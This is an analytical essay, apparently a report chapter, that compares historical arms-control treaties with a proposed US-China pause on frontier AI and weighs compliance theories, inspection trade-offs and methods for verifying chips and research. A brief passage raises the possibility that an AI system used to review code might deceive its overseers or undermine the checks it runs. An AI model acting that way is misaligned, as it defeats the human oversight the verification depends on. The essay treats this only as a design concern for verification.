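*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how competition moved from battleships to other ships. The navies had nearly filled their allowances for battleships but had barely started on those for aircraft carriers, and each navy could turn two unfinished hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of the six carriers that Japan sent to Pearl Harbor were such conversions. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit in 1927, and the powers settled on one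 only in London in 1930.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank article from the R Street Institute that favours talks but opposes signing anything, treats the treaty as a warning. It argues that the other powers had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised, so the treaty had rewarded the country most willing to abandon it. But the United States hadn't built all the ships the treaty allowed, because Congress wouldn't pay for them. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were also convinced they could beat Japan in a new race. The treaty stopped one expensive naval race for more than a decade, though it didn't, and probably couldn't, stop the powers from becoming enemies.

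### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting material to bombs. The five don't have to accept the same inspections. In return for their commitments, the other parties get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

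*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the IAEA, founded in 1957, as a weaker version of the agency proposed in the Baruch Plan. The Baruch Plan's agency would have owned the world's uranium, but by the 1950s geologists had found too much ore for anyone to control every mine. Any treaty that relies on controlling something scarce, including chips, runs the risk that it will become plentiful.

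Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. Many of the countries that held back were allies of the United States or the Soviet Union and relied on their protection, and others could never have afforded a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

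Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also helped some states towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI proposals that reward members with chips carry a similar danger.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they were so afraid of nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more. Fear surely helped, but the United States exempted itself from compulsory inspection, and the countries that agreed to it had no nuclear weapons to give up.

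If the United States and China agreed on an AI pause and then offered other countries access to AI in exchange for joining, the second step would look much like this bargain. The treaty is a less useful precedent for the first step, because it didn't require the nuclear powers to give up anything they had.

### Limits between two superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union made separate agreements about their own arsenals. The first, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It didn't limit warheads, so both sides kept adding them by putting several on a missile. As with the naval treaty, competition moved to what the negotiators had left out. A cap on training compute alone would likewise push AI companies towards better algorithms.

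START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to cut the long-range arsenals. New START followed in 2010 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the political science site Good Authority. Under SALT I, each side had relied on satellites to count the other's launchers. The START treaties added regular visits by inspectors. Both countries announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

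The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 and has around 12,000 now. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow with the fall in their stockpiles. The end of the Cold War must also account for much of it. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. But the treaties let each government check that the other was making the cuts, and they continued to limit both sides after relations worsened again.

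These limits have now expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, the news agency UNB reports. Russia said it would still observe the limits. In September 2025 it offered to keep doing so for one year after the treaty expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States hadn't replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump wrote that day that the two countries should negotiate a better treaty instead. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear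 Arms Control*.

Trump wants the next nuclear treaty to include China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept a limit because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its own build-up, and that this would be hard for him. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the result useful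 but "woefully insufficient" and notes that no negotiations are under way with Russia or China.

Two countries have less reason to agree to limit a weapon or technology when a third is catching up. This is less of a problem for AI at present because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

### Germs and gas

Two other treaties ban a whole class of weapon for strong and weak states alike. The first is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors to check that they comply.

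President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear ones to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also saw that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so it suited the United States if nobody had them.

The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty's final text and signed it, but then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to the programme in 1992. A senior Soviet scientist who defected that year said that he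 and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying.

The R Street Institute argues that the treaty left honest countries worse off because it restrained them but not the Soviet Union. This probably overstates the military harm, since the United States had abandoned the weapons for its own reasons and could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. But if one country used a pause to build superintelligence in secret, its rivals might have no way to deter it. The Soviet programme is the most worrying precedent for an AI pause because a major power hid a large effort for nearly twenty years in a field where weapons research looks much like ordinary research.

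The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, includes the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. It has more than 190 parties. Egypt and North Korea have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched them destroy it. Russia and the United States, which held more than nine-tenths of the total, both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of all declared stocks in July 2023.

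Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention kept or made the weapons it bans. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The convention's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Britain blames Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, but Russia denies responsibility. The convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but no party did so in its first 25 years.

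Even so, two rival powers watched each other destroy nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and kept none of what they had declared. They lost little militarily, because gas works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits, and both countries had better weapons. Iraq had found gas effective in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers who lacked that protection, so its military value depends on who uses it and against whom.

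The convention also let the chemical industry keep operating, subject to inspections and some trade controls. It bans dangerous chemicals only when they are held for a prohibited purpose, so a company can still make a precursor of mustard gas if it is going to turn it into ink. American chemical companies helped to design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. A pause would halt AI companies' main activity, so they would have far less reason to help.

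### The cloning treaty that nobody signed

Human cloning should have been easier to prohibit than any of these weapons. It had no military use and hardly any market, and after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it.

Countries negotiating a UN treaty on human cloning agreed on banning cloned babies, but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both, while Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to allow the research. France and Germany had suggested banning cloned babies first and leaving the research for later, but their opponents feared that this would amount to approving the research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question,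 and a year later the two sides gave up on a treaty.

In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on human cloning instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration is not binding, and Britain immediately said it would continue with research. Yet more than twenty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Many countries have banned the practice in their own laws, cloned animals often die young or before birth, and few people want a cloned baby badly enough to try. States may therefore refrain from something without a treaty, and they may fail to agree on a treaty even when they all oppose the same thing.

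Campaigners for an AI treaty could face the same difficulty. A government might agree to prohibit superintelligence but refuse to restrict the research that leads to it, and supporters of a pause regard a ban without those restrictions as useless. A narrow ban on cloning was at least workable because everyone can tell an embryo in a dish from a baby, but nobody has found such a clear line in AI.

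### When do states hold back?

These cases suggest that states more often accept limits on a weapon or technology when it has little military value, when only a few states have it, or when the strongest states can keep what they already have. The table compares the cases on these three points and includes the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed on before any army had widely deployed them.

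| Case | Military value to the leading states | Few states dominant? | Did the strong keep theirs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | High | Yes, one | No | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty | High, but at great expense | Yes, five | Yes, in part | Held until the mid-1930s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | High | Yes, five | Yes | Nine nuclear states today |
| SALT I to New START | High | Yes, two | Yes, in part | Large cuts, no limits since February 2026 |
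| Biological weapons | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | Yes, two | No | Massive secret violation |
| Chemical weapons | Low | Yes, two | No | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
| Human cloning | None | No | Nothing to keep | Non-binding declaration |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | They kept other lasers | Binding ban, mostly respected |

The third condition seems to matter most when a weapon is valuable. States limited battleships and nuclear missiles by agreeing on how many each could have, and the nuclear powers accepted non-proliferation because it applied to everyone else. Treaties that required powerful states to give up a weapon entirely succeeded only when those states could do without it. The Baruch Plan failed even though a single state dominated nuclear technology, and it would have required that state to end up with no bombs.

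States more readily give up things with little military value, but this pattern explains what they sign better than what they do afterwards. American officials thought germ weapons were nearly worthless, so they were content with a treaty that had no inspections, but the Soviet military thought the weapons were useful. Cloning doesn't fit the pattern well at all, since it has no military value and yet wasn't easy to ban.

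Hindsight can also mislead, because people readily conclude that a weapon was never much use once it has disappeared. Generals in the 1920s expected gas to be decisive in the next war, and battleships turned out to matter less than the admirals at Washington thought. Eight cases, chosen partly because they are famous, can't prove a rule, but they give reason to doubt that the United States and China would both give up something they thought would decide the balance of power.

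Under a pause, each country would keep the models it has, and the United States would keep its lead, so a pause has more in common with the naval and missile treaties than with the Baruch Plan. China would be in a position similar to Japan's in 1922. It might accept second place if it expected to fall further behind without an agreement, but an agreement that kept it behind for decades could come to seem as unfair to China as the 5:5:3 ratio did to Japan.

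### Can states ban something before it exists?

Sceptics of a pause often object that nuclear treaties came only after nuclear weapons. Even after the world had seen Hiroshima, it took 23 years to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 27 to get SALT I. A pause on superintelligence would have to come before anyone has built it.

Before the atomic bomb was built, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it and open talks on controlling it. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Bohr left the White House believing he had made a good impression, but he had mainly given the impression that he might be a security risk.

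States have sometimes banned weapons before they were in use. In October 1995, governments agreed to prohibit lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance, which armies were close to having. A Chinese company was already advertising one at arms fairs, and the American army, which had been about to produce another, cancelled it that month. More than 100 states have joined the ban, including the United States and China, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale. The Red Cross helped win support for the ban by describing in detail what it would mean for thousands of young men to come home blind, so people could picture the harm although hardly anyone had suffered it.

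The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed any there. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, which accompanied SALT I, stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide systems that neither yet had. Finke thinks this treaty resembles an AI pause, because both countries gave up a possible future advantage over each other. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

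These examples show that states sometimes act in advance, but they don't make a ban on superintelligence look likely, because governments gave up little in each case, or at least thought so. A soldier can shoot an enemy instead of blinding him, and the blinding laser treaty allows lasers for aiming, measuring distances and disabling equipment. A missile on the ground can do most of what a bomb in orbit can, for less money. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both doubted that missile defences would work, and feared that trying to build them would only provoke the other side into building more missiles.

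An early ban on a more useful weapon failed. At The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. No army had such shells yet. In April 1915 the German army attacked at Ypres with chlorine released from cylinders, which the ban didn't cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Governments agreed on a broader ban in 1925, after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. Summerscales says the strong stigma against gas helped keep the major powers from using it in the Second World War, though each side also feared that the other would retaliate with gas.

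Supporters of a pause can point out that weaker AI systems might do enough damage to frighten governments before stronger ones cause a catastrophe. The AI Risk Repository, a database cited by Finke, recorded 370 incidents involving AI in 2025. But most of these resulted from people misusing the systems, and more misuse wouldn't show that superintelligence is uncontrollable. To persuade doubters, a warning would have to look like a small version of the danger, as the Antarctic ozone hole did.

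### What kind of thing is AI?

AI is in some ways easier to restrict than the weapons in these treaties. Nobody would have to destroy an arsenal, and a treaty would need to cover only a few companies and chip factories. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. That is still true of ordinary AI, but the cost of training the best models has since risen beyond what most governments could afford. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

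The R Street Institute objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", since the size of a model is a poor guide to what it can do. The compute caps in the AI proposals are meant to be that equivalent. Like compute, tonnage was an imperfect measure. It didn't show how dangerous a ship was, and limits on it steered navies towards carriers. A rough measure can still be worth having if it slows the most dangerous work. But better algorithms make a compute cap less effective every year, while shipyards never discovered how to build a battleship with a third of the tonnage.

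In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that governments can borrow red lines and crisis hotlines from nuclear arms control, but not its means of enforcement. He says nuclear programmes need rare materials and visible facilities, while AI draws on data, algorithms, chips and skilled people from all over the world. His argument is strong for AI in general but weaker for the largest training runs, which do need visible facilities. It would become stronger if developers learned to do without them.

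The commercial value of AI is a greater obstacle. In the 1940s governments owned nearly everything nuclear, and nobody was making money from it. Private companies develop most AI, and millions of businesses use it. Chemical weapons came from an industry just as large, but negotiators could ban them without banning fertiliser or ink. Separating harmful uses from beneficial ones would be harder with AI, because a more capable general-purpose model would be better at both planning attacks and designing drugs. A treaty that stopped the development of such models to prevent attacks would also give up the improvements in drug design.

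There is also no obvious point at which a country has enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. The United States and Russia could accept a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each because another thousand would have added little to their safety. If each improvement in AI brings a further advantage, neither country can stop and feel secure while the other continues. Only governments that expected superintelligence to destroy the country that builds it as well as its rivals would have a reason to stop that did not apply to warheads.

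## What makes states keep their promises, and could an AI pause be checked?

If the American and Chinese governments signed a treaty to pause AI, each would have to keep its promise for years without being sure that the other was doing the same. No court or police force could compel either of them to comply. Yet governments keep most of their treaty promises, and scholars have argued since the 1990s about why.

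### Help or punishment?

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. A treaty's wording may be so vague that two governments honestly read it differently. A government may lack the money, staff or control over its own companies to keep its promise, or its economy may change in ways that nobody could prevent. If these are the usual causes, punishment is the wrong remedy. Sanctions are expensive, only powerful countries can impose them, and they can start a cycle of retaliation that does more harm than the original breach. Chayes and Chayes preferred to settle disputes by discussion, help governments that can't afford to comply, and make every government's behaviour easier to see. They thought this visibility would deter even deliberate cheats, who have less to gain if others are likely to find out.

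Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this the managerial school. They accept that states generally comply with treaties, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut orchestra rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Similarly, governments choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

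How much enforcement a treaty needs, then, depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty gives states little reason to cheat, so it needs little enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other stops complying for a while. The threat of two periods without the treaty is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. At a cut of about 37 per cent, only permanent punishment is enough, and the two countries can't sustain anything deeper.

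Their evidence comes partly from arms control. SALT I froze missile launchers when the United States was building no more of them, and its successor, SALT II, would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, governments made deeper commitments as they strengthened the penalties. Under the GATT they had authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation almost automatic. (It didn't stay that way. In 2019 the United States brought the WTO's appeals body to a halt by blocking the appointment of new judges.)

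Some breaches look deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the finished ships were closer to 36,000. The American navy relied on a clause that let countries add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships, the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced, is harder to excuse. Downs and colleagues also cite the giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down in 1937, after the treaty's limits had lapsed.

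The weak point in Downs and colleagues' argument is that nobody can observe a treaty's depth directly. START I and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles required real cuts and contained no formal penalties, yet both sides made the cuts. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. That may be right, but their theory is difficult to test if they can explain away its best counterexamples. They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because producers had made most of the early cuts before ratification. The complete phase-out that followed was much deeper and was supported by trade bans, so the protocol's later history fits their argument better than its early history does.

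A pause would be among the deepest commitments states have ever made, since companies would halt their main activity and governments would give up the chance of a decisive lead. The enforcement account therefore fits it better than the managerial account does. But the enforcement account assumes that each side could gain by cheating. If both governments feared superintelligence enough, the pause would become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. Each would then need only reliable information about the other's compliance, and the managerial account would be right about AI. Negotiators can't count on this, because a treaty has to survive changes of government, and a later president or general secretary may see superintelligence as a prize.

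The managerial account also applies to honest mistakes. Nobody has yet precisely defined which research makes general-purpose AI more capable, so a university could easily break a ban on it by accident. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for this by giving a government accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself before the matter goes further.

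Wagman argues that perfect checking is impossible, and that the aim should be to make detection likely enough and the penalty severe enough that states are better off complying. A higher chance of detection can partly make up for a lighter penalty, and vice versa. If a government would gain 90 by cheating successfully and lose 10 if its rival found out, it will be tempted to cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 90 per cent. If it would lose 90, a 50 per cent chance is enough. The potential gain from superintelligence is very large, so an AI pause would need an excellent chance of detection, a severe penalty or both. Detection also has to come early, because a penalty is of little use once the cheating state has what it wanted.

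### When inspections are too dangerous to accept

Better detection usually means letting in a rival's inspectors, who may also learn military secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would be better off agreeing to the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors look anywhere. But those inspectors may also learn how a base is defended or how few shells it has, and their government can use this in a war. An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to reassure their government without putting the inspected state in danger.

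A numerical example shows how this can rule out any agreement. Suppose state A inspects state B, whose openness ranges from 0 (no inspectors) to 100 (inspectors everywhere, all the time) and equals the percentage chance of catching B if it cheats. B would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if A found out. B therefore stops expecting to gain from cheating when the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, because 0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20. But each point of openness also adds 1 to what A could gain by attacking B. A would lose 50 by attacking, including the benefits of the agreement, so it would rather attack if openness rose above 50. A needs openness of at least 60 to deter cheating, but B can't safely allow more than 50, so no level of inspection satisfies both.

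| Situation | Least openness that deters B from cheating | Most openness that is safe for B | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 50 | No |
| A's satellites add 20 percentage points to the chance of detection | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Inspectors learn half as much of military use | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Undetected cheating gains B 180 instead of 30 | 90 | 50 | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one state can arm and the other watches. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state that can arm could open up further. In an appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can with AI.

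The second and third rows of the table match real cases. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers. Satellites couldn't track the smaller, mobile missiles under discussion in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The negotiators eventually limited access to missile factories and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

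Iraq in the 1990s resembles the first row of the table. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that protected him. That service was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so the inspectors had good reason to look there. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, which gave him good reason to refuse. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

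Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. This is doubtful, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and perfect inspections wouldn't have changed that. Other scholars attribute arms control failures more to domestic politics. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Still, negotiators clearly considered the trade-off. British ministers opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown the French how poorly prepared Britain was to defend them.

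For AI, the trade-off could be mild in one respect and severe in others. A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, so each country can probably count the other's largest sites without on-site inspections. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing. To find out, inspectors would have to enter sites that may also hold military data, customers' records and a company's most valuable code. The temptation to cheat may also be very large, as in the last row of the table.

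The MIRI draft also worsens the trade-off by gathering chips into declared sites so that inspectors can watch them and other countries can disable them more easily if a government breaks the agreement. A government that complied would give its rival a list of targets. Governments might tolerate this if both lists were equally complete and each side could threaten the other's sites, but either might still fear a surprise attack on computers that its economy and armed forces relied on.

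Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could reduce the danger by telling governments only whether the other side was complying, though they note that both governments would have to trust it and that spies might infiltrate it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives up much of this protection. Inspectors sent to a suspicious site may report only what bears on the agreement, but the agreement's technical body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both governments would probably insist on seeing the evidence for themselves, but each will want to reveal less as the other sees more.

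### Finding the chips and checking their use

Scher and colleagues propose that governments find the chips by combining compulsory registers with sales records, electricity data, satellite pictures and tips from insiders. They think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

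New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could start at these factories and track each chip to a declared site. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to be there too.

After finding the chips, inspectors would need to check what they were being used for. Under the draft, companies could keep running existing models (inference) but could not train large new ones. Inspectors would check a company's account of its chips' work against their power use, heat output and network traffic, and would rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slower cables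 could limit a site to inference. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Most of this is possible now, and the IAEA does similar work at nuclear sites, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Governments can't yet check chips remotely with any confidence. Engineers would first have to develop built-in monitoring that even a national government could not secretly disable. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress a year later and kept the same range. Replacing existing chips with the new ones might then take another four years, while refitting them might take one or two. Until then, checking would require foreign inspectors inside data centres, which the trade-off makes hard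 to accept.

Better algorithms weaken these checks even if inspectors find every chip. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The draft's limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

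Drafters have therefore made their thresholds easy to change. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review thresholds at least once a year, and another by different researchers to revise them as often as every couple of months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China accept it. Lower thresholds keep the cap effective, but they also give inspectors more places to visit, so the draft restricts research too.

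### Checking research

Research is harder to check than chips because it leaves less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft would leave twice that much unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes a cluster that inspectors are more likely to notice. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can do such work.

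Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups:

- Eight are for secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and international search warrants.
- Twelve are for organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, such as today's AI companies. They include resident auditors, automated review of computer code, and advance registration of research plans.
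- Five are for monitored chips. For example, inspectors could review large training runs for new methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.
- Three would keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

The total of 28 is a little inflated, because Scher acknowledges that five, including all three in the last group, aren't verification in the usual sense. Several of the others are weak or unproven. For instance, scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, and a signed statement from an employee denying banned research would not stop a determined cheat.

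Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where a researcher who contacted foreign inspectors would take a far greater risk. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

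Scher favours automated checks for declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible breaches, so no foreign inspector would have to see the rest. Like the missile sensor of the 1980s, this would ease the trade-off. But both sides would need assurance, which no one can yet give, that the system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not itself trying to undermine the checks.

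Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and one that grows as AI improves. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they could assume that a banned project needed skilled people, who might talk, and they thought existing models weren't obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. By 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A secret project run by AI would have few employees who could inform on it. Inspectors at declared sites would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether companies were training new ones, though monitoring software raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people.

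| Question for inspectors | Methods available now | Methods that need development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Registers, sales records, satellites, informants | Chips that securely report their location | Small clusters |
| What are they doing? | Inspectors on site, cameras, power and network measurements, switching chips off | Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips | Judging the work of capable models |
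| Is anyone doing banned research? | Informants, interviews, intelligence, resident auditors | Trustworthy automated review of code and model use | Secret data centres |

Even imperfect checks might achieve a lot. Scher, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft, guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. This speculative estimate applies to companies and universities more than to a government that has decided to cheat. Scher also warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents, and remains uncertain how well countries could verify such restrictions.

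### What happens after a breach?

Finding a violation only helps if somebody acts on it. Under the MIRI draft, if discussion fails, the Executive Council can demand closer monitoring, order a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A government that takes such action must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop when the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

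The Council makes such decisions by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had cheated. Short-notice inspections also require consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country suspected of cheating has no right to refuse such an inspection. The Council could act against smaller countries, but the United States and China, which matter most, would each have to rely on their own intelligence and power against the other.

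Sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both, and might take years to change anything. The managerial school's objection that sanctions work mainly against weak countries is especially strong here. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

Military force works faster, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force must be explicit to deter governments that wrongly see superintelligence as a benefit. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds. The promise not to retaliate would matter most just after a government had been bombed, when that government would be least likely to keep it.

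The legal case is also disputed. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Countries outside the agreement would face attack for breaking rules they had never accepted. The draft also allows force on "credible evidence" that a government is about to begin forbidden work, but that evidence could be wrong. In 2003, many American officials sincerely believed they had such evidence about Iraq, and they were mistaken.

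Scher and colleagues mention one penalty that would not require bombing. The two countries could build switches into their chip clusters so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would require new hardware, and it would let each government cripple the other's AI systems even if nobody had cheated.

The remaining penalty is for the injured side to resume its own AI development. This needs no council, and responding in kind is the only penalty in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. The threat is believable from a government that mainly fears falling behind, though resuming may come too late if the cheat already has a long lead. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone can't make the threat convincingly, because carrying it out would bring the disaster it signed the treaty to prevent closer.

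## How long could an AI pause agreement hold?

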